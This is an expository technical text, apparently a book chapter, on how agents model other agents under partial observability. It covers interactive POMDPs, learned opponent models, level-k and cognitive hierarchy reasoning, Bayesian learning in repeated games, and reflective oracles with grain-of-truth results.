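Sometimes the action is easy to recover and only the policy is hidden. The driving planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) infers another car's latest action from the change in that car's velocity. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about a hidden parameter that affects how the car responds to others.

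Knowing another agent's policy is not enough to predict its next action, because the action also depends on what the agent has observed, which is hidden too. In an earlier example, the chance that the hidden car would go fell to 1% when the first driver sounded the horn. This could be because the hidden driver hears the horn 90% of the time and always waits when he does, but goes one time in ten when he misses it. Whether the first driver should sound the horn again depends on how likely the hidden driver is to have missed it, so the first driver needs a belief about what the hidden driver has heard.

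### Interactive POMDPs

The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi includes all of this in one belief over interactive states. An interactive state (s, m) pairs a physical state s with a model m of the other agent, which includes how that agent gets observations from the world.

An agent using an intentional model treats the other agent as rational, with beliefs and preferences, and predicts its action by solving its decision problem. Subintentional models predict actions without assuming any aims. The simplest gives every action the same probability. In another, fictitious play, the first agent assumes that the other draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which the first agent estimates from experience.

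Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's model. An agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe, as the driver does with the horn.

The update has the same factors as before, plus one for the change in the other agent's model:

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) Pr(a | m) T(s′ | s, c, a) O(o | s′, c, a) Pr(m′ | m, s′, c, a), summed over s, m and a.

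To calculate the last factor, the first agent considers each observation the other might have made, weights it by its probability, and works out how the other would have revised its belief. The update therefore has two parts, one for the world and one for the other agent's belief about it.

No algorithm can carry out the update exactly when beliefs nest without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise, as in an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can also model level-1 agents, and so on.

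### One update in the two-player tiger game

In the two-player version of the tiger game, Ann and Bob face the same two doors. On each turn, each player either listens or opens a door. As in the one-player game, a listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. The listener also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. This signal correctly indicates what the other player did 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong signals occurs 5% of the time. If anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door before the next turn. Bob's action doesn't change Ann's payoff on the same turn.

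Suppose there are three turns and Ann is a level-1 agent. She thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and she knows that Bob thinks so too. She listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. She then updates her belief in three steps:

1. She solves Bob's decision problem. With no idea where the tiger is, he does best to listen, so she gives that action probability 1.
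2. She works out what Bob may have heard. If the tiger is on the left, he heard a growl from the left with probability 0.85, and now thinks there is an 85% chance that it is there. Otherwise he heard one from the right, and thinks the chance is 15%. If the tiger is on the right, the probabilities of the two growls are reversed.
3. She corrects for her own growl. She multiplies the cases with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then rescales them.

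| Tiger | Bob heard a growl from | Before Ann's growl | After Ann's growl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 42.5% | 12.75% |

Ann is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that Bob also thinks the left is more likely. Hearing no creak doesn't change these estimates, because she already knew that Bob would listen.

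On the second turn Bob is still only 85% sure which side the tiger is on, so he listens again. If Ann hears another growl from the left, she becomes 97% sure that the tiger is there. Two growls from the same side would make Bob more than 90% sure, which is enough for him to open the opposite door on the last turn. Ann can therefore predict a 70% chance that he has also heard two growls from the left and will open the right door, a 4% chance that he has heard two from the right and will open the left door, and a 26% chance that he has heard one from each side and will listen again.

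Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this kind of agent with one that treats Bob as fixed noise, with a 10% chance of opening each door on every turn. Even when Ann starts with no idea what Bob believes, she can predict his second move much more precisely after one update. She gives a 96.6% chance that he will listen, and 0.9% and 2.5% chances that he will open one door or the other.

Creaks are more direct evidence of a hidden action. Suppose Ann thinks Bob has a 10% chance of opening each door and an 80% chance of listening, and then she hears a creak from the right. Multiplying the probability of each action by the probability of that creak given the action yields 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for opening the right door, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for listening, and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for opening the left door, so there is a 67% chance that he opened the right one. If she had been 97% sure that the tiger was on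 the left, she should now be only about 64% sure, before accounting for any new growl.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution, a creak can lead Ann to open a door she would have avoided at the start. She infers that the tiger has probably moved and that Bob, who has just lost his own information, will not open a door in the next two turns. If she then hears two new growls from the same side, she opens the opposite door.

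### What carries over, and what it costs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that interactive POMDPs keep several properties of ordinary ones if the nesting is finite. The current belief is still a sufficient record of the past. Value iteration, which computes the best value with one turn left, then two, and so on, still converges to a single answer. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor, which is the weight given to a reward one turn later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error shrinks by at least 10% each round.

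The value function, which gives the best expected utility for each belief, is also still piecewise linear and convex. The crossing shows what that means. If p is the probability that the hidden car goes, each plan's value is a straight line:

- Proceeding is worth 10 − 110p.
- Stopping is worth 2.
- Listening, then proceeding on silence and stopping on noise, is worth 8.4 − 26.8p.

The driver can always get the highest of the three values. Proceeding is best when p is below 1.9%, listening is best from 1.9% to 23.9%, and stopping is best above that. A planner can store a limited set of lines instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

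The costs are much higher than for an ordinary POMDP. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, identify three sources:

- Dimension: the agent needs a belief about the other's belief as well as the physical state. Bob's probability for the left door can be any number from 0 to 1, so even the tiger game has infinitely many interactive states.
- History: the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in an ordinary POMDP.
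- Nesting: each extra level multiplies the work. With ten models at each of three levels, the agent has to solve roughly 1,000 POMDPs.

Hoang and Low reduce all three by assuming that the other agent can see the true state. The first agent can then calculate the other's action for each physical state in advance, and needs a belief only about the physical state. Hoang and Low show that this approximation is good when both agents have accurate sensors and reliable control over their actions. It would be poor in the tiger game, because it predicts that Bob will go straight to the prize.

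Other methods keep the full structure but examine only part of it. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) uses random samples to estimate the other agent's beliefs, payoffs and level of nesting. Its method performed better than those with subintentional models. Planners can also merge models that predict the same behaviour.

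An agent can track nested beliefs without solving the whole planning problem. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a virtual learner that estimates what its human teacher thinks it knows. The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a rule, such as colour or shape, and the learner has to infer the rule. If the teacher seems to overestimate what the learner has understood, the learner points out a rule it hasn't yet excluded.

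Thirty people taught this nested learner and two others that tracked only the rule. All three learners sometimes made two statements at once, and people chose more informative cards after the nested learner's pairs of statements than after the others'. People also rated the nested learner's feedback as more useful, but their teaching sessions with it weren't significantly shorter, and many couldn't tell the learners apart. The task may have been too easy for the extra tracking to matter much.

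### Teams that plan together

Interactive POMDPs are for agents that plan separately and may have conflicting aims, whereas a decentralised POMDP is for a team with a single shared payoff. Someone works out a policy for every member in advance, and each member then acts on its own observations. A member may not see what its teammates do, but it knows their policies, so it doesn't have to infer π. If the two cars at the junction belonged to one delivery company, the company could tell drivers on the side road to wait, and nobody would need to listen for engines. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman's result about agents with a shared goal applies here, so such plans can still be very hard to compute.

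Communication makes the problem easier. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) explains that if teammates can tell each other everything they do and observe, the whole team needs only one belief about the physical state. If they can share only some of this, they still have to infer the rest. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), each language-model agent maintains its own belief. It predicts how the world will change, based partly on what its teammates probably intend, then corrects the prediction using what it sees or what they tell it.

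### Learning from one's own observations

The Bayesian update requires the agent to know how likely each observation is after each action. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) remove this requirement by training a neural network to make the inference. Their method, LIAM, uses an encoder to condense the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, and trains a decoder to reconstruct what the other agent saw and did from those numbers.

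During training, the researchers supply the correct answers, so the encoder learns to pick out the parts of the agent's own experience that reveal the other agent's experience. They then remove the decoder. During play, the agent chooses its actions from its current observation and the encoder's output.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. In the first, two agents must each go to the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they must communicate by message. The second is a foraging game in which some food takes two agents to collect. In the third, LIAM controls prey that must escape from three predators. They compared LIAM with an agent that received the others' observations and actions during play, and with one that had a memory but no separate model of the others. In all three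 games, LIAM's average score was closer to the first agent's than to the second's.

In the colour game, LIAM could identify both its own colour and the other agent's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps. In one episode, a red agent had wrongly concluded by the seventh step that it was blue, and headed for the blue landmark. It then sent several different messages, saw how the other agent reacted, and turned towards the red landmark. Leaving the agent's own actions out of the encoder's input lowered LIAM's scores significantly, because the other agent's reactions are hard to interpret without knowing what it was reacting to.

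Papoudakis and colleagues trained and tested LIAM on the same ten policies in each game. The results show that it can recognise familiar behaviour from limited evidence, but they don't show whether it can model an agent whose policy it hasn't seen. Training also requires a record of what the other agents see and do.

In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) replace the encoder with a transformer, which can relate any two moments in the agent's history, and add the agent's past rewards to the input. They report better predictions and higher scores than earlier methods, including LIAM, but they too draw the other agents from a fixed set of policies.

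*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) examines when this kind of inference is useful. Two agents compete for seven items of food on a small grid with walls, and each can see only nearby squares. One uses a network to map where its opponent is probably heading. Evenly matched agents would average 3.5 items each.

When the agents could see only two squares away, the one with the map averaged 3.33 items, and a similar agent without it averaged 2.69. Blanking the map after training lowered the first agent's score to 2.23. When the agents could see five squares away, blanking the map lowered the score by only 0.48 items, compared with 1.10 at two squares. These drops may exaggerate the value of the inference, because the agent had never seen a blank map in training.

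The map gave no clear advantage against an opponent that races the agent to the food nearest to it. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's goal depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows. The map also helped little on a grid with five items close together, because an agent that lost one could quickly reach another.

These results come from a training method that worked reliably. With a less stable method, agents without the map often learned badly, while those with it never failed completely. Much of that benefit remained when the agents played with a blank map, so it came more from training with the map than from using it during play. Petran and Edelkamp trained only three agents per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

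### When observations cannot separate the possibilities

Suppose the hidden car is electric and makes the same faint hum whether it goes or waits. Because the hum is equally likely in both cases, the factor O cancels out and the probability of going stays at 10%, however many times the driver hears it. A driver with a prior of 5% will proceed and one with a prior of 10% will stop, though both have updated correctly on the same evidence. LIAM has the same limitation. Papoudakis and colleagues note that if another agent's actions don't affect what LIAM observes, it can only learn an average of the possible behaviours.

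Two policies can also be impossible to tell apart, even when every action is visible. Suppose a seller makes one offer to each buyer, and 60% reject it. Half of the buyers value the product highly, but the seller never learns which. The buyers who value it less could all be rejecting the offer along with 20% of those who value it highly, or both groups could be rejecting it 60% of the time. Observing more rejections can't show which is true.

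In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) show that this kind of ignorance need not lower the learner's payoff. They call two strategies observationally equivalent if both lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the learner does. If the learner always observes its own payoff, any plan earns the same on average against two equivalent strategies, so the two strategies have the same best responses. The seller's prior determines its beliefs about keen buyers, but the offer earns the same under both explanations.

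By this definition, going and waiting are not equivalent even for an electric car, because a driver who proceeds will find out which one happened. But the driver finds out too late, and possibly through a crash. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee applies to repeated play in which the learner keeps trying every option often enough, which is reasonable in poker but not at a junction.

Ganzfried (2025) proves in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that an agent's estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy if the agent keeps using a set of strategies that together produce observations compatible with only one opponent strategy. Reaching every situation in which the opponent has to choose is not sufficient. Always playing the best response to the current estimate is not sufficient either, because it may never produce the missing evidence. For example, a driver who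 always stops gets 2 every morning but learns nothing about the electric car.

In practice, best responses may still produce enough evidence. Ganzfried tested his method on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which players who fold don't reveal their card. The method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents, always using the best response to its current estimate of the opponent's strategy. By the end, it was earning an average of 0.573 per hand, while a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned 0.576. An older method that considered only ten possible strategies earned 0.557. The most profitable equilibrium strategy, which doesn't adapt to the opponent, earned 0.173.

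An agent needs much more evidence in larger games unless it already knows what kinds of behaviour to expect. Nguyen and colleagues used Leduc poker, in which each player has 468 information sets, and measured how much a learner lost by not knowing the opponent's strategy. One of their methods assumes that the opponent mixes strategies from a library of 48. When the opponent did so, the loss fell after 468 hands to less than 1% of what a learner would lose by assuming that the opponent plays at random. Methods without a library did not do as well even after 46,800 hands.

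When the opponent's strategy was not in the library, using the library worked no better than assuming random play. Nguyen and colleagues' other method, which has no library, reduced the loss to about 6% after 46,800 hands.

Nguyen and colleagues, like Ganzfried, assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same. An opponent who realises that someone is learning from its play may change its strategy or choose actions that mislead the learner.

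## Modelling an agent that is modelling you

The opponents in those poker experiments kept to one strategy while a learner studied them. An opponent that also studies the learner is harder to predict, because its next move depends on what it expects the learner to do. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe two computer programs playing matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Each program has unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's source code. Neither can randomise, so each will definitely show either heads or tails, and each should seemingly be able to predict the other's choice. But if the first program is going to show heads, the second will predict this and show tails, and the first will predict that and show tails as well. For every possible pair of choices, one of the programs would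 have done better to show the other side.

The usual way to predict a program is to run it. Here the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever shows a coin. Memory is a problem too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Ann can store a copy of Bob's program, but she can't store everything Bob is thinking if that includes everything she is thinking.

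A large computer can simulate a much smaller one, so the problem arises when both players have equal computing power. Giving both a better machine doesn't help. Even a device that could tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop would only let them predict ordinary programs, and an opponent using the same device is not an ordinary program.

### Stopping after a few steps

An agent can cut the reasoning short. The standard example is a game in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2. A level-5 player would pick 6.6, and a level-10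 player would pick 0.9. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel reported an experiment in which groups of 15 to 18 students played this game without talking to each other. The average guess in the first round was about 37, and many guesses were close to 33 or 22. Two-thirds of 37 is a little under 25, so a level-2 player would have done well and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Over the next three rounds, as the students saw the results, their guesses fell towards 0.

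Level-k players hold an odd belief, that everyone else stopped exactly one step before they did. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, a player instead believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the average level. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a λ of about 1.5 fits behaviour in many games. That puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest at higher levels. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at a lower level, so she thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. Players at higher levels pick lower numbers, but never below about 22, because they allow for the many people who don't think very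 hard. The model reproduces Nagel's average of 37 if λ is about 1.1.

The two models can make very different predictions about the same opponent. One example is the junction game in which both drivers have the same payoffs and a level-0 driver goes half the time.

| Driver's level | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Goes half the time | Goes half the time |
| 1 | Waits | Waits |
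| 2 | Goes | Waits |
| 3 | Waits | Waits |
| 4 | Goes | Waits |

In the first model, a level-2 driver is certain the other driver will wait, so goes. In the second, the same driver thinks there is a 20% chance of meeting a level-0 driver who goes. That is far above the 7.3% break-even point, so this driver and all higher-level drivers wait. If the shares at each level are the same in both models, the hidden car goes 41% of the time in the first model and 11% in the second. The first driver should stop in either case, but if a crash would be less severe, the right decision could depend on the model.

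Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, extend both models to games with many steps. They offer their framework as a computable relative of the interactive POMDP. The agent doesn't know λ, so it starts with a gamma distribution over it, with parameters a and b and a mean of a/b. After m rounds in which the other agent has played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the new estimate of λ is

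(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

If a = 3 and b = 2, the agent starts with an estimate of 1.5. Three rounds at levels 2, 3 and 3 raise it to 11/5 = 2.2. The agent then works out a policy for each level, starting with the lowest, and then its own best response.

Several approximations keep this manageable. Each policy depends only on the current state, and the agent treats the levels of different opponents as independent. The most important approximation is QMDP, which Zhu and colleagues use to estimate the best response to a mixture of levels. An exact answer would require solving a POMDP, because the other agent's level is hidden, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP over an unlimited future. With QMDP, the agent calculates what each action would be worth if it knew the other's level, for each possible level, and averages the results according to its belief.

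The shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whatever the agent does, so it assigns no extra value to gathering information. Suppose the driver in the crossing example can spend a moment either listening for an engine or sitting with the windows closed. QMDP values both at 9.2, the same as a clear view. Their true values are 5.72 for listening and 2 for sitting with the windows closed.

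The update also requires the agent to know which level each move came from. At the junction, level-k drivers at levels 1, 3 and 5 all wait, so a driver who waits could be at any of them. Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later work, so we don't yet know how much these simplifications matter in practice.

Both models avoid the regress by having each agent assume that others reason less deeply than it does. When two level-2 players meet, each wrongly believes that the other is at level 1 or below. An agent can revise its estimate of λ, but as long as it stays at its own level, it can't consider that the other might reason as deeply as it does. This may be harmless in a single game against strangers, where most people stop reasoning after a few steps anyway, but it is a serious handicap against a capable opponent whom the agent will meet many times.

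### Learning to predict the other player

In repeated play, an agent could skip the reasoning and learn from what the other does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learning can lead players to equilibrium even if none of them is trying to reach one. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions and has a separate belief about each opponent's policy. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them.

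The theorem's one demanding condition is that each player's belief must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policy the other player actually follows. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that neither player rules out anything that could really happen. Under either condition, for any margin ε > 0, there is a time after which play looks almost exactly like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching to another policy.

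Suppose Ann gives Bob's true policy a probability of 1 in 1,000. The odds in favour of that policy double whenever it made Bob's latest action twice as likely as her other hypotheses did on average. After ten such rounds it is slightly more likely than not, and after twenty the odds are better than 1,000 to 1. Ann can therefore be badly surprised only a limited number of times. She may never identify Bob's policy, since other policies might produce the same actions, but her predictions of his actions become nearly correct. If Bob's predictions of her actions also become nearly correct, each is playing a best response to a nearly correct belief, which is close to the definition of equilibrium.

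If a player starts out giving a policy zero probability, no evidence can raise it. So the players need a list of possible policies that is sure to include the ones they will actually use, which are themselves best responses to beliefs about the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a list that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on it cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no fixed round and defects only after the opponent does. Once anybody has defected, a player who assumes the opponent's policy is on this list expects defection for the rest of the game and should defect too. Before that, the player only has to choose when to start defecting, if ever, and the list includes a policy for every choice. The best response is therefore always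 on the list, and two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

This no longer holds once the list includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected once against a tit-for-tat opponent may do best to cooperate again and accept one round of retaliation, but no policy on the longer list does that.

In matching pennies, an agent's model of its opponent can fail by the second round. Suppose Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ, and each thinks the other either always shows heads or always shows tails. Both happen to show heads in the first round. Ann is now certain that Bob will always show heads, so she shows heads again. Bob is equally certain that Ann will show heads, so he switches to tails. Ann had given this zero probability, so Bayes's rule doesn't determine what she should believe next. Bob's policy was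 a good response to his own belief, but Ann had only considered policies that never switch.

Ann could add Bob's policy to her list, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why such repairs may never end. With a longer list, Ann's best response may change to a policy that isn't on Bob's list. If he adds it, his best response may change too, and Ann would have to extend her list again. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to it.

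No list of deterministic policies can contain both players' best responses in matching pennies. If one did, each player would learn to predict the other's next coin almost perfectly. Ann would then match Bob's coin and Bob would avoid matching hers, but they can't both succeed.

### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar turned this kind of conflict into a general theorem in 1997. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as a clash between four properties that one might want a class of policies to have:

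- Players who use policies from the class learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every policy that randomises, the class has a deterministic version, which takes only actions that the original takes with more than some minimum probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

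In a repeated game like matching pennies, no action is safe against everything the other player might do, and a player who has to move first does worse than one who sees the other's move. No class has all four properties in such a game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better, so this result doesn't apply and the short list could work there.

To sketch the proof, suppose one of Ann's policies is nearly best, and consider its deterministic version. Swapping heads and tails in that version gives Bob a policy that always shows the opposite coin, so Ann loses every round if she plays the deterministic version against it. But she also learns to predict Bob's coin, and with that prediction she could win every round. Her original policy takes the losing actions with substantial probability, so it isn't nearly best.

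Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, so that a win might be worth 1.003 instead of 1. A player who maximises expected utility has a reason to randomise only when heads and tails are exactly equally good. If the random amounts can be any real numbers in a range, an exact tie has probability zero. Both players therefore choose definite actions, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them is passing up an easy win.

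These theorems show that Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth assumption is much stronger than it sounds, at least in games where each player wants to outguess the other. They don't show that Kalai and Lehrer made a mistake. For more than twenty years, nobody knew of a large class of policies that satisfied the assumption.

### Programs that can ask about each other

The solution came from a device that Fallenstein and colleagues had invented for the two programs playing matching pennies. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute itself. A program consults a *reflective* oracle by naming a program, an input for that program and a number p. The question is whether the named program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The rules for answering are short:

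- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The named program may itself consult the oracle, and random answers keep this from causing a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong, because the program never outputs 1 after a yes and always does after a no. Answering yes 60% of the time also fails, because the program then outputs 1 only 40% of the time and the rules require a definite no. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. That probability equals p, so the rules allow a random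 answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2

and asks whether that probability is greater than one half. (The values must lie between 0 and 1.) If the answer is yes, it takes the first action, and otherwise it takes the second.

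In matching pennies, let h be the probability that Bob shows heads. Heads is worth h to Ann and tails is worth 1 − h, so the formula comes to h, and she asks whether h is greater than one half. If it were, she would definitely show heads, and Bob, using the same method, would definitely show tails, which would make h zero. If h were less than one half, the same steps would make it one. So h must be exactly one half, and so must the probability that Ann shows heads. Their choices look random because both players are asking about an exact tie, not because either has decided to toss a coin.

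Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. At the junction, either driver can wait while the other goes, or both can randomise, and the oracle determines which of these happens. It therefore partly serves the purpose of a priority rule on a real road. The drivers don't have to agree on anything because they share the same oracle from the start.

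### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a class with a grain of truth. The construction has four steps:

1. List every program that can consult the oracle. Each one describes a world the agent might be in, including any other agents there.
2. Some programs run forever without producing an output. Let the oracle fill in the missing probabilities, so that every program makes complete predictions.
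3. Give each world a positive prior probability, and average their predictions. A program with access to the oracle can calculate this average, so the average is on the list too.
4. Find the best policy for the averaged world by asking the oracle to compare actions. A program with access to the oracle can do this as well, so the list already includes worlds in which other agents follow such policies.

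With ordinary programs, the construction fails after the first step. An agent that averages over all computable worlds and plans perfectly isn't itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains another agent like it. The oracle puts the agent in the same class as the things it reasons about, and that class also contains every computable policy, including tit-for-tat.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply, because some randomising policies in the class have no deterministic version. One such policy consults the oracle in round t about the t-th program on the list and does the opposite of that program. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one disagrees with this policy in at least one round. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the class contains only payoffs that a program with the oracle can generate, and nature can't add arbitrary real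 numbers to them. The oracle can also create exact ties by how it fills in missing probabilities. Someone who thinks actual payoffs vary continuously may feel that this avoids Foster and Young's problem more than it solves it.

The 2016 paper also shows that a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium when players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second a third, although either could win every round by exploiting the other's habit. Neither ever experiments, because each began with a strong belief that leaving its routine would bring a reward of zero forever. They never reach an equilibrium, even though their beliefs about what they see are accurate.

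Thompson sampling fixes this. The agent picks a world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then picks again. Because it sometimes acts on worlds it considers unlikely, it explores enough to find out whether its pessimistic beliefs are correct. In any computable game, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1. They still don't learn what would happen in situations that never come up.

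### What later work added

By 2016 there was a class with a grain of truth and a proof that Thompson sampling converges in unknown games. The original question, about Bayesian players in a known repeated game, was less settled than it looked. Leike and colleagues had written that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies needed.

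Their paper supplies both. They build one policy that can stand in for an unknown opponent because, for each policy in the class, it gives any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that policy gives it. Players who start with this policy as their belief about the opponent and always play best responses meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time, although they aren't required to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the construction to games with more than two actions and to players with different sets of actions.

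Self-AIXI, an agent introduced in 2023, chooses its next action by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them all. The results about it assumed that its own policy belonged to the class of policies it considered possible, but did not show that a suitable class existed. Wyeth and colleagues also provide such a class, as do Meulemans and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time.

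Meulemans and colleagues go further by dropping the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Their *embedded* agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. It therefore updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so it reasons evidentially when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent.

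Suppose the agent gives 60% probability to universes in which the other player runs the same program, and 40% to universes in which the other player cooperates half the time regardless. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.2. With the payoffs used earlier (2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector), the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would naturally hold such beliefs, since a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two different programs.

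Given a grain of truth, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is nearly best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to others', and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, because the agent may be wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes, and it may be cooperating because of that mistaken belief. It must also always give every available action some probability, because it can't condition on an action it is certain it won't take.

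Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth, and also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor gives the probability of the next symbol in a sequence, averaged over all programs that can query it. The average excludes programs that run forever, whereas a reflective oracle fills in probabilities for them. But all agents must start with the same prior, and each can query the inductor only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

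Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead might still approach perfect planning, because their predictions of their own later behaviour already reflect the planning they will do then. The proof needs a further condition on how the agents value unfamiliar actions, and Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for the simplicity-based beliefs they favour. The condition can be dropped only if the agents plan further and further ahead as time passes.

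### An answer without a deadline

Work from 2016 showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, as are policies that use them. This means an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually gets as close as one likes to the right answer. The theory is still hard to use in practice because the program's output doesn't show when the guesses have become reliable.

Whether a program will ever stop is a simple example of a limit-computable question. One can run the program, guess "no" while it runs, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. This method is eventually right about every program, but its "no" is never safe to rely on. A driver with a limit-computable policy might get "stop" after one second of calculation, "proceed" after two and "stop" again after an hour. She has to act at some point, and the theory gives her no way to know whether the current answer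 is final.

The method for approximating the oracle has the same flaw on a larger scale. Leike and colleagues put all possible questions in an infinite list. At stage k, their algorithm looks for a consistent set of answers to the first k questions, running each program for k steps and rounding probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to each stage only finitely often, but it cannot determine which return is the last. By stage 10, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to the first ten questions.

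Learning could be slow even with a finished oracle. A common choice of prior gives a program n bits long a weight of about 1 in 2ⁿ, so if a policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, its odds might have to double 1,000 times before the agent gave it much weight.

Two bounded agents may also make inconsistent predictions about each other. The theory rules this out by giving them the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to satisfying it. If Ann and Bob each approximate the oracle and stop at different stages, they may reach different answers to the same question about each other. At the junction, Ann might rely on the equilibrium in which she goes first while Bob relies on the one in which he does.

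## What would have followed from a different action

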